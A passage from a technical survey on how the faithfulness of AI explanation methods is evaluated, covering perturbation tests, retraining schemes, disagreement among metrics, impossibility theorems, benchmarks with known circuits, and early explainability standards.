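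Strange inputs can also raise a score. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if a tester restores an oval region on a plain background, the classifier may label it a balloon with high confidence. They therefore start insertion from a blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges around the restored parts. They use a constant colour to fill the gaps in deletion, because a good classifier can infer a small blurred region from its surroundings. They write that the aim of deletion is "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". That aim is risky for a test of faithfulness because a heat map could score well by highlighting the pixels whose replacement causes the most confusion, even if the model didn't rely on them in the original image.

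The problem is probably worse for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness, because keeping only five words of a 500-word review leaves something much less like a normal review than deleting those five would. A dishonest developer could also exploit the problem. Slack and colleagues showed how by training a model to recognise made-up applicants and treat them differently. Researchers who replace activations inside a network instead of inputs face the same problem.

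### Retraining on the damaged inputs

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain. The tester uses an explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, then replaces the top-ranked pixels, say 30%, with the average colour. The tester then trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The new network has seen such replacements in training, so a large fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels held useful information.

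They tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information. They deliberately used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy soon began to fall, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

On three large image datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps from 15 noisy copies of each image, did much better than random.

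The main objection is that ROAR never tests the model being explained. According to *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on choosing baselines, ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset more than it indicates anything about a particular network. Suppose a lending model uses an applicant's postcode and ignores a column giving the area's average income, which carries much the same information. A faithful explanation names the postcode. But when the tester deletes the postcodes and retrains the model, it learns to use the area's average income instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the faithful explanation scores poorly.

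Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems but argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. For duplicated information, they suggest removing progressively more features and looking for a sharp drop once every copy is gone. That wouldn't help the explanation of the lending model, because there is no reason for a faithful ranking to put the ignored column near the top. For models that explicitly discard some features, they advise masking those features before retraining, which would help here if the tester knew that the model ignored the column.

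*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a method marks the bird in every photograph of a bird, the damaged images contain bird-shaped holes, which the network can learn to recognise. Accuracy then stays high, so the method scores badly even though it found the bird.

ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods at five levels of removal on three datasets and trained five networks for each combination, or about 1,350 networks. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three trainings each, and used a collection of small images because 120 trainings on ImageNet would have taken too much computation. Nobody could retrain a large language model from scratch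 this many times to compare a few explanation methods.

### Better filling and lighter training

It takes less computation to leave the model unchanged and make the missing pixels less obvious. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduces ROAD (Remove and Debias), which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds some noise. The filled image looks more like a photograph than one with grey holes does, and the outline of the removed region is harder to see.

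The paper compared the rankings of explanation methods with and without retraining, using this filling in both cases. The rank correlation was 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first. ROAD therefore gives nearly the same ranking as the retraining procedure, without training any new networks. The ranking could still be wrong, because ROAD can have the same faults as the retraining test. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports one such fault, a persistent "blurriness bias" in both ROAR and ROAD.

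Filling also has a drawback, because a better filling may restore more of the removed information. If a program reconstructs the missing part of a wing from the rest of the bird, the classifier still identifies a bird, and the heat map that marked the wing scores poorly. The result then depends on the filling program as well as on the model and the explanation.

A newer compromise is fine-tuning, which means training the existing network a little further instead of starting again. The tester trains it on inputs with random parts missing until it can handle the gaps, then runs an ordinary deletion or insertion test. The same fine-tuned network can be used for every explanation method being compared. Because the gaps are random, they don't reveal the class through their shape, unlike the bird-shaped holes.

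However, the fine-tuned network differs from the one in use. It may give the same outputs on complete inputs but have learned to rely on other features when its usual ones are missing, which is the behaviour the test measures. Fine-tuning on small scattered gaps may also not prepare the network for one large gap. A developer can avoid the mismatch by training with gaps from the start and deploying that network, but an auditor who has to test a model already in use cannot.

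## Do the metrics agree, and could one of them be the right one?

Anyone can build a three-word model on which two metrics conflict, so the conflicts in the film-review example might be rare in practice. To find out, researchers apply many explanation methods to real models, score the methods with many metrics and compare the rankings.

### How well do the rankings match?

In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) compared nine faithfulness metrics on models that read documents such as letters, forms and receipts. They applied 13 explanation methods to four models across eight datasets and ranked the methods on each metric. For each pair of metrics, they calculated the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

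Five of the nine metrics correlated strongly with one another: sufficiency, faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate, and two scores that summarise how the output changes as features are removed in order of importance. Sensitivity-n, which removes random subsets of features, correlated moderately with these five, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Monotonicity correlation was weakly related to one other metric, and infidelity and monotonicity were unrelated to any.

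Two metrics can have a correlation of 0.6 and still disagree about which explanation method is best. Suppose one ranks four methods in the order A, B, C, D and the other ranks them B, A, D, C. These rankings have a correlation of 0.6, but A is first in one and B is first in the other. B is also first in the order B, A, C, D, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the first ranking.

Saifullah and colleagues call infidelity and monotonicity unreliable in this setting. Monotonicity gives an explanation a 1 if the model's score moves steadily in one direction as the tester perturbs the features in order of importance, and a 0 if it doesn't. Most explanations got a 0, which a little noise is enough to cause. Infidelity was nearly the same for every method except the two that use attention weights. But the version they tested adds random noise to the model's raw inputs, whereas the other faithfulness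 metrics replace whole words or patches of the image. Yeh and colleagues had shown that infidelity depends on the choice of perturbations, so another version might have done better.

The strong correlations may also be partly due to the set-up. Every metric that needed a baseline used the same one, and so did the explanation methods. Occlusion won overall. It probably had an advantage because, like most of the faithfulness metrics, it replaces features with the baseline and records the change in the output.

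*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) found wide disagreement among metrics in a larger comparison called LATEC. It tested 17 methods on flat images, 3D medical scans and 3D point clouds, using 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness. The table shows how six of the faithfulness metrics rank three of the methods on flat images, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst). LRP Attention starts from a network's attention weights.

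| Metric | LIME | Occlusion | LRP Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Insertion | 17 | 12 | 4 |
| Deletion | 17 | 15 | 6 |
| ROAD | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Sufficiency | 9 | 10 | 17 |
| Infidelity | 16 | 14 | 6 |

LIME does poorly on almost every metric, but LRP Attention ranks first on ROAD and last on sufficiency. Across all 11 faithfulness metrics, LRP Attention's ranks have a standard deviation of about 6. Ranks drawn at random from 1 to 17 would have a standard deviation of 4.9, so these metrics agree about LRP Attention no better than chance.

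Klein and colleagues tested statistically, for each method, whether the ranks from different metrics varied less than random ranks would. On images, the metrics agreed by this test in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP (SHAP's regression version) and two related methods, but in only about 27% of cases for Occlusion and three others. Some of the agreement was on low ranks, as most faithfulness metrics placed KernelSHAP among the worst methods. The choice of model or dataset had little effect on how much the metrics disagreed.

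This makes it easy for researchers to favor one method through their choice of metrics, even unintentionally. Many studies use only one or two metrics for each quality, and some average several into a single number, which can hide disagreement between them. LRP Attention's average faithfulness rank is 7.5 out of 17, but it came first on three metrics and 16th or 17th on three others. Klein and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of the ranks next to the average. They also could not reproduce the finding from Hooker and colleagues' retraining test that VarGrad did much better than random. In their own tests, adding VarGrad to existing methods did not substantially improve faithfulness.

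As early as 2020, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, to metrics for saliency maps. According to Shanklin and colleagues' summary, the metrics did not measure the same notion of fidelity.

Explanation methods also disagree with one another, which is a separate problem. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues on how methods rank features differently. In the document models, occlusion, integrated gradients and raw attention weights did best overall, but they gave very different explanations of the same model. On one collection of scanned documents, up to 80% of the features that raw attention ranked highest were parts of the page image, while integrated gradients mostly picked out text. A developer checking whether the model relies on text would get opposite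 answers from these two methods.

### Testing a metric

Researchers have tried to settle such conflicts by testing the metrics. For example, Chan and colleagues (2022) checked how often a metric scores a faithful explanation better than a random one. Passing this test seems a reasonable minimum, since a metric that scores explanations no better than noise is useless, but several metrics can pass and still conflict with each other.

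Suppose the film review also contains the word "film", which the model ignores. "Charming" scores better than "film" on both comprehensiveness (0.2 against 0) and sufficiency (0.6 against 0.8, where lower is better), so both metrics correctly rank a word the model uses above one it ignores. But they still rank "must" and "charming" in opposite orders.

If the tester had instead chosen "must" as the faithful explanation, comprehensiveness would pass again but sufficiency would fail, because "must" without "see" scores 0.8, the same as "film". The result depends on which explanation the tester assumes is faithful, and for most real models nobody can check that assumption independently.

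MetaQuantus, a tool that Hedström and colleagues published in 2023, doesn't need a known faithful explanation. It tests whether a metric's results stay stable under slight noise and change when the disturbance is severe. This can expose metrics like the monotonicity score above, which gave nearly every explanation a 0. But a metric can pass the test and still measure the wrong thing.

Agreement among metrics does not show that they are correct. Klein and colleagues included three metrics of complexity, meant to measure how concise and understandable an explanation is, and the three almost always agreed. They rated maps from GradCAM and attention methods as more complex than most, but Klein and colleagues thought these maps looked less noisy and more localised. All three metrics treat each pixel separately, so a few scattered dots count as simpler than one compact patch. If Klein and colleagues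 are right about how people see the maps, the metrics agree because they have the same flaw.

### What an attribution can't tell you

Even an attribution with an excellent score may not answer the user's question. An applicant may want to know whether raising or lowering a feature would improve the result. A developer may want to know whether the model responds at all to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of attribution methods can't guarantee better answers to these questions than random guessing.

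The family consists of methods with two properties. A method is complete if it follows the sum rule that Shapley values satisfy:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = s(x) − average of s over the baseline

An attribution method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

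When a model has only one feature, completeness determines that feature's attribution, so a small example can show how the proof works. Suppose three lending models use only income. The applicant earns £30,000, and the baseline is £40,000. Each model's score changes in a straight line between the incomes shown, with the same slope just below £30,000 as just above it.

| Model | Score at £30,000 | Score at £32,000 | Score at £40,000 | Attribution of income |
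|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 18 | −10 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 18 | −10 |
| C | 8 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

Earning £2,000 more would raise the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B. Income has the same attribution in both, so no rule for reading the attribution can give the right answer for both models. Model C behaves exactly like model A near £30,000, but its attribution for income is zero, so an applicant who took zero to mean that income doesn't matter would be wrong.

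This mistake occurs in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. In general, a Shapley value close to zero doesn't show that a criterion has no effect.

The same construction works with many features, because if the model ignores everything except income, linearity reduces the problem to the one-feature case. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, some model has both.

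The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the input, and that some of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about, as £40,000 does here. The second is that the possible models include some that behave within that range in the way the user wants to detect, and follow straight segments outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

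Suppose the user has a rule that turns an attribution into the answer "rises" or "falls". Its specificity is the lowest chance that it answers "rises" for any model in which the score rises, and its sensitivity is the lowest chance that it answers "falls" for any model in which the score falls. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No rule that uses only a complete and linear attribution can achieve a sensitivity and specificity that add up to more than 1. A coin toss reaches that total with 0.5 for each, and always answering "rises" reaches it with a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.

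This result describes the worst case, and trained networks might rarely behave like model B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks on eight datasets of tables and images, training ten networks for each. To get the right answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

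The theorem doesn't rule out several options. Most attribution methods correctly describe a model that is itself linear. A plain gradient can reliably show whether a smooth model responds to a sufficiently small change, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline. Anyone with access to the model can also change the feature and rerun the model. Two runs, at £30,000 and £32,000, distinguish model A from model B. Bilodeau and colleagues find that once the question is precise, repeated runs like this can do better than many methods that are more complicated.

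The −10 is still correct as a comparison, since under both A and B this applicant scores 10 points less than someone who earns £40,000. But it shouldn't be treated as a prediction of how the score would change if the applicant earned slightly more.

### No explanation fits everywhere

Another theorem comes from *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), in which Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju describe many explanation methods as fitting a simple function to the model in some neighbourhood of the input. They conclude that no method can be the best in every neighbourhood, and call this a "no free lunch" theorem.

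LIME has this difficulty with the bank's rule from the first section. For the refused applicant, the formula "income minus 22" gives the exact score until income reaches £35,000, where the 6-point jump occurs. A straight line fitted to incomes from £25,000 to £45,000 would be more accurate over that range as a whole, but less accurate near £30,000.

Some explanations are still better than others for a given purpose. The first line is better for someone who wants to know about a rise of a few thousand pounds, and the second is better for someone comparing applicants across the whole range. The problem doesn't arise if the model is as simple as the explanation. But a metric's test cases also have to come from some range, so explanations fitted to similar cases will score higher. A benchmark that tests small changes and one that tests large changes could rank the same two explanations in opposite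 orders without either being wrong.

### The choices inside a metric

Shanklin and colleagues argue that this is the usual reason why faithfulness metrics disagree. They break a metric down into three choices:

- the comparisons, meaning which altered inputs the tester sets against the original
- the assessment rule, meaning which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour
- the aggregation, meaning how the separate results become one number

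They rewrite eight metrics in this form and check that each new version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Here are five of them:

| Metric | Comparisons | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs with changes drawn from a chosen distribution | The attributions predict the size of the drop | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random sets of features replaced | Larger sums of attributions go with larger drops | Correlation |
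| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | A large drop | One comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Inputs with more and more of the top-ranked features disturbed | Large drops | Average |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | A high remaining score | One comparison |

Comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve have the same assessment rule and differ only in their comparisons, whereas sufficiency has a different assessment rule. The scheme covers only tests that leave the model unchanged, so it excludes ROAR, which trains new models.

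Two surveyors might disagree about which of two flats is bigger because they have different ideas of what "big" means. They might instead share the general idea but measure it differently, one by floor area and the other by the number of rooms. Or they might both measure floor area, and one might misread the tape. A better tape would resolve only the last disagreement.

Shanklin and colleagues think that most faithfulness metrics disagree because they measure different things, as floor area and number of rooms do. A faithful explanation makes an accurate claim about the model, but an attribution or a rationale doesn't specify what that claim is. The rationale "must" could mean that the prediction depends on that word, or that the word is enough to support the prediction. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second. In the film review, only the first is true. Similarly,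 a list of attributions could be a forecast of what happens when each feature changes, a ranking by importance, or a way of picking out the top few features.

Their constructed example supports this reading. It has four features and gives a score for every combination that the metrics use, so nothing has to be estimated. One of three competing explanations has a perfect infidelity score of 0 but is the worst of the three on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. More data or a better estimate would not remove that conflict.

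### Would better validation find the right metric?

Seth and Sankarapu see the variety of metrics mainly as a failure to standardise. Because studies use different metrics, their results are hard to compare. Metrics also have many settings, which a researcher can adjust until a favoured method wins. A researcher can also tune an explanation to score well on one metric without describing the model any better. Seth and Sankarapu want researchers, companies and regulators to develop core metrics that are reliable and hard to manipulate.

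The worry about manipulation is justified. A company selling LRP Attention could report its first place on ROAD in LATEC and leave out its last place on sufficiency. If faithfulness can be interpreted in several ways, testers have even more reason to choose and defend one interpretation before they see the results.

The two positions overlap. Seth and Sankarapu want metrics suited to particular sectors and uses, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that a particular use can narrow the choices, as it does for some of those involved in a credit-refusal notice. They differ over what validation can achieve. Once a tester has decided that a rationale is presented as sufficient, validation can show whether a metric measures sufficiency reliably or is distorted by unfamiliar inputs, but not whether the rationale should have been presented that way.

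Seth and Sankarapu also want metrics to draw on human judgement. This suits measures of usefulness but not measures of faithfulness, for the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg gave.

It is unclear how much of the disagreement in real comparisons arises because metrics test different claims, and how much comes from poor measurement. Deletion and region perturbation both remove the parts of an image that an explanation ranks highest, and both rate the explanation higher when the model's score falls. Yet LATEC ranks Occlusion 15th on deletion and 3rd on region perturbation. The two metrics differ in details such as how much of the image they remove at each step and what they put in its place. The gap could mean that they test different claims, one about single pixels and the other about regions, or that they test the same claim and at least one measures it poorly. Shanklin and colleagues concede that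 some choices, including what should replace a removed feature, could be seen as changing the claim or as affecting how well it is measured.

Their analysis is also limited in how much agreement it can reveal. They include a metric in the scheme only if it assesses the model by its output scores, so unsurprisingly all eight metrics share the same basic standard of accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition doesn't meet that condition because it is based on the model's reasoning process. If two networks had identical outputs but different internal computations, each of the eight metrics would give any particular explanation the same score for both networks.

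## Can datasets and models with known answers supply a ground truth?

To test an explanation method or a metric properly, researchers need cases where they already know the right explanation. They have looked for such cases in human-annotated texts, synthetic data, models with a planted flaw, and models built to run a chosen algorithm. Each of these gives researchers more control over what the model does than the one before.

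### Passages marked by people

In ERASER, a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, an explanation can score well by picking out the passages that people marked as relevant. Those passages may differ from what the model used, so agreement with them measures plausibility, which is how DeYoung and colleagues use it.

People may not know which parts of an input are informative. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a model may use a real pattern in the data that experts haven't discovered, so the experts could reject a correct explanation.

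### Data made from a known rule

Researchers who generate their own data choose the rule that produces the labels, so they know which features the rule uses. OpenXAI, a benchmark from 2022, can generate such data and scores explanation methods on many metrics. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) write in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that OpenXAI's developers intend it mainly for studying how a model works.

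*A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* (Moustafa, 2025) introduces a newer suite of datasets, each with 10,000 cases and 48 features. Different rules label different groups of cases, and a record shows which features determined each label. Moustafa generated 4,082 datasets, trained a standard model on each, and kept 11 that range from the worst predicted to the best. On the hardest of these, the model has probably not learned much of the rules, so an explanation that matches the rules may not match how the model makes its predictions.

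An experiment in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows how far the features a model uses can differ from those that determine the outcome. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by adding up 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. It can easily ignore a gene that affects the response if it already uses a correlated one.

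Chen and colleagues explained this model with two versions of Shapley values. The interventional version fills in absent features independently of the present ones, and gives zero credit to any gene the model ignores. The observational version fills in values that usually occur together with the present ones, so an ignored gene can get credit if it is correlated with one the model uses. The observational version found more of the 40 genes, although the ignored genes had no effect on the model's output, as the interventional version correctly showed.

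The result reversed when the question was about the model. Chen and colleagues trained another model to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. They conclude that an attribution can be true to the data or true to the model, and that the right choice depends on what the user wants to know.

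### A feature that helps without being informative

The two aims conflict most sharply over a kind of feature that statisticians call a suppressor variable. Let s be the target, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let n be noise that has nothing to do with it. A model receives two features, x1 = s + n and x2 = n. If the noise is equally likely to be 1 or −1, there are four equally common cases:

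| s (target) | n (noise) | x1 | x2 | x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Someone who knew only x1 would have to guess in the two middle cases and would be right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who knew only x2, because each value of x2 is equally common in both classes. But x1 − x2 cancels the noise and always gives the correct class, so the best model uses x2 even though x2 alone contains no information about the target.

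This can easily happen in practice. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need the patient's age to tell whether a reading is unusual.

For the model x1 − x2, with each feature's average, zero, as its baseline, the Shapley values are x1 and −x2. In the second row of the table these are 0 and 1, so the uninformative feature gets all the credit. Wilming and colleagues worked out what many methods do in a more general version of this example. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all gave the suppressor some credit.

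Perturbation metrics reward this. If a tester sets x2 to 0, the model outputs 0 in both middle rows and no longer distinguishes them, so x2 appears important. A method called Pattern gives x2 no credit because it measures how each feature varies with the model's output across the data. In the table, x2 is 1 as often when the output is 1 as when it is −1, so its score is zero.

Haufe and colleagues count any credit given to x2 as an error. They argue that people use attributions to draw conclusions about the world as well as the model, and that these conclusions hold only if every credited feature is statistically associated with the target. A doctor who sees that age influenced the diagnosis might reject a sound model because the disease is unrelated to age. A regulator might see that a hiring model uses sex and conclude that it discriminates, when the model may be using sex to remove an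 irrelevant difference from another feature. A scientist might waste time investigating x2 as a possible cause.

They also question whether the model "uses" x2 at all. If the noise changed in the real world, x1 and x2 would change together and the output would stay the same.

On the other hand, changing x2 while keeping x1 fixed does change the output. With x1 at 2, moving x2 from 1 to −1 raises the output from 1 to 3. An engineer who took a score of zero to mean x2 was unnecessary and retrained the model without it would lower its accuracy from 100% to 75%. Chen and colleagues don't discuss suppressors, but they prefer attributions that are true to the model when the goal is to explain the model itself. Similarly, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes interventional Shapley values as the natural choice for debugging.

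If faithfulness means accuracy about what the model does, an explanation that credits x2 is faithful, and a benchmark that penalises it measures something other than faithfulness. Haufe and colleagues accept that different users need different explanations. One of their examples is a developer who wants to know every feature the model uses so they can delete the rest, and who therefore needs x2 on the list. The doctor and the regulator need to know what role x2 plays, which a single attribution number can't show.

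Requiring an association with the target also causes problems when features matter only together. Suppose a light is on exactly when two switches are in different positions, and each switch is set at random. Neither switch alone is associated with the light, so the criterion would deny credit to both, although together they determine whether the light is on. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a feature has no measured importance when considered alone, but correctly has some when the measure accounts for the other feature.

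Benchmarks with suppressors therefore need careful reading. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) uses images that contain tetrominoes, the four-square shapes from Tetris, at known positions. The background is white noise, noise with correlated pixels, or a real photograph. According to *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), explanation methods failed to highlight the tetrominoes consistently, and edge detectors that ignore the model sometimes did better.

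When the background pixels are correlated, a method might mark the background because the network really uses it to remove noise. The network can't do this with white noise, whose pixels contain no information about one another. But even with white noise, the network may need only part of a tetromino to recognise it, and a faithful heat map would leave out the rest.

### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can get closer to the truth about a model by planting a shortcut in its training data and checking that the model relies on it. For example, they could watermark every training photograph of a horse and train a classifier to distinguish horses from cars. If adding the watermark to a photograph of a car changes the output to "horse", and removing it from a photograph of a horse changes the output to "car", the classifier relies on the watermark and a faithful explanation should mark it.

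Such shortcuts also arise by accident. *Feature salience* (2026) describes a prominent case in which an explanation method highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses.

The known answer is especially clear for the models that Slack and colleagues built to discriminate, because those models used only race or sex on realistic inputs. LIME and SHAP both ranked race first when the attempt to hide its use failed. The known answer is less complete with a watermark, because the check shows that the watermark matters but not which other pixels matter or how much credit each should get.

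A method might also pass the horse test for the wrong reason, marking the watermark just because it stands out. *Feature salience* raises the possibility that methods favour anything with sharp edges or other striking structure. Haufe and colleagues cite a controlled study that found such a bias. The methods mostly credited certain image features whether these were informative, irrelevant to the target or absent from the training data.

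The test therefore needs a second classifier, trained on photographs in which horses and cars are equally likely to have a watermark. The researcher has to check that adding or removing the watermark doesn't change this classifier's output, because a model can use even an uninformative watermark as a suppressor, subtracting it from the object it covers. A good method should mark the watermark for the first classifier but not for the second.

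### Models built to run a known algorithm

Researchers can also fix a model's inner workings in advance. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns a program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used for most language models. A transformer consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Researchers write the program in RASP, a language whose basic operations match what these components can do.

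One such program computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". An MLP block marks each letter with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it isn't, and then an attention head averages the marks. For "xbxb" the marks are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the final answer is 0.5. Tracr assigns each step to a particular component, so the circuit is known from the start.

But these transformers are unlike trained ones. As Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) explain in *InterpBench*, most of their weights and activations are zero. They also never store several features in the same activations, whereas researchers think trained networks do. A method that works on these transformers might not work on trained ones.

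Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to imitate both the internal steps and the outputs of the compiled ones. They assigned each step of the program to a component of the new network. During training, they replaced a component's activations with those from another input and made the matching swap in the compiled model. Suppose the network reads "xbxb" and they swap in the marks for "xxxb", which are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The compiled model now outputs 0.75, and training pushes the new network to do the same.

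In an earlier version of this training, components with no assigned step could still affect the output. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also swapped activations in those components and penalised any change in the output. In the example, the output would have to stay at 0.5. The full benchmark has 86 models, and they trained the 16 main ones until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on separate validation data.

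Gupta and colleagues concede that even these circuits may not be a perfect ground truth. Replacing the activations outside the circuit with their averages had almost no effect on the output, but setting them to zero sometimes changed it a lot. They add, however, that many researchers consider setting activations to zero an unreliable test.

The benchmark is also less varied than its size suggests. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) considered 84 of the benchmark's models, excluded one as defective and set aside 48 because their circuits duplicated those of eight others.

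### How much of the known circuit do methods find?

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods for finding circuits on the 16 main models. ACDC, which tries removing connections and discards those that make little difference, did best overall. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection, did poorly. EAP-IG, a variant that averages gradients as the integrated gradients method does, performed statistically indistinguishably from ACDC.

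Tan and colleagues later reran the methods on 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench. The table shows the median results when each method could choose no more connections than the true circuit contains. Edge-wise Subnetwork Probing uses gradient descent to learn which connections to keep.

| Method | Share of chosen connections that belong to the circuit | Share of the circuit found |
|---|---|---|
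| ACDC | 71% | 56% |
| EAP-IG | 58% | 58% |
| EAP | 60% | 59% |
| Edge-wise Subnetwork Probing | 50% | 47% |

Even on small networks with known circuits, the best methods typically missed about two in five of the circuit's connections. The results look much better on AUROC, a more common measure. AUROC is roughly the chance that a method ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside it. Tan and colleagues' own method, which learns from the known circuits of other models, had a median AUROC of 0.946 but found only 46% of the circuit under the size limit.

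The two figures are compatible because circuits are small. Suppose a network has 1,000 connections and 57 of them form the circuit. A method that ranks 33 of the circuit's connections in its top 57, and the other 24 somewhere in the next 93 places, has an AUROC of at least 0.94. But taking the top 57 as the circuit would miss 24 of its connections and include 24 that don't belong.

### Does success carry over to large trained models?

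Gupta and colleagues found some signs that their InterpBench models are realistic. They trained ordinary transformers on the same tasks, ran ACDC on these, the InterpBench models and the Tracr models, and disabled the components ACDC rejected. As they varied how many components ACDC rejected, the accuracy of the InterpBench models tracked that of the ordinary transformers more closely than the accuracy of the Tracr models did. The InterpBench models' weights were also distributed much like those of the ordinary transformers. But the ordinary transformers were small too, and each performed only one task, whereas a large language model performs many tasks with the same components.

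Gupta and colleagues recognise this limit but call their benchmark a "worst-case analysis". They argue that if a method can't find the circuit in these models, it won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. This seems too strong, because a method could also fail for reasons peculiar to the built models. They noticed that gradients in the InterpBench models were very small, possibly because of the demanding training, and suggest that this might explain EAP's poor results. EAP might not have this problem in an ordinary model.

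Directly checking whether the results transfer to large trained models would require known circuits in those models, and Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain ones that are provably correct or unique. Researchers usually rely instead on a circuit worked out by hand in GPT-2, an early language model. The circuit completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside this circuit affected the output more than some inside it.

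ACDC clearly did better than Subnetwork Probing on InterpBench, but an earlier comparison that relied mainly on hand-made circuits rated the two about equal. The hand-made circuits may have been too inaccurate to show the difference, or ACDC's advantage may be specific to small, artificially constructed models, and neither comparison is enough to determine which explanation is right.

Haufe and colleagues think benchmarks with known answers are best at exposing failures, because no set of artificial cases can cover everything that occurs in real ones. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a failure that occurs in both InterpBench's artificial models and ordinary pretrained language models: circuit faithfulness scores are sometimes higher for the worse of two equally large circuits.

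## What have standards bodies, regulators and researchers agreed so far?

Standards bodies and lawmakers have had to write rules about AI explanations while researchers still disagree on how to score them. They have agreed on some vocabulary, lists of desirable properties and several duties to give reasons, but they agree much less on how to check whether those reasons are true.

### Formal standards

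The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission write voluntary technical standards. Their specification on explainability, TS 6254, published in September 2025, defines explainability as a property that lets a given audience "comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" (ISO/IEC, 2025). This requires the audience to understand the system's real reasons. Someone who believes a false explanation doesn't understand those reasons, but would probably report that they did.

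Most of the specification lists ten kinds of stakeholder, from developers to the people a system affects, and sorts explanation methods by audience, form and technical approach. About two of its roughly 65 pages cover how to evaluate the part of a system that produces explanations. It probably sets no metric or threshold, because its stated scope is to describe methods and give guidance, and none of its headings mentions either.

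The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. A system should give reasons for its outputs, its audience should be able to understand them, and they should correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. The third principle, which NIST calls "explanation accuracy", is close to faithfulness. NIST distinguishes it from the accuracy of the system's decisions. The principles do not include tests, and NIST notes that researchers were still developing ways to measure explanation accuracy.

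In 2024 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 2894, a guide to the types of explanation method, where each one applies and how to evaluate it. IEEE guides contain recommendations, not requirements. The institute also started a project, P2976, to define what a system must do to count as explainable, which would come closer to a pass mark.

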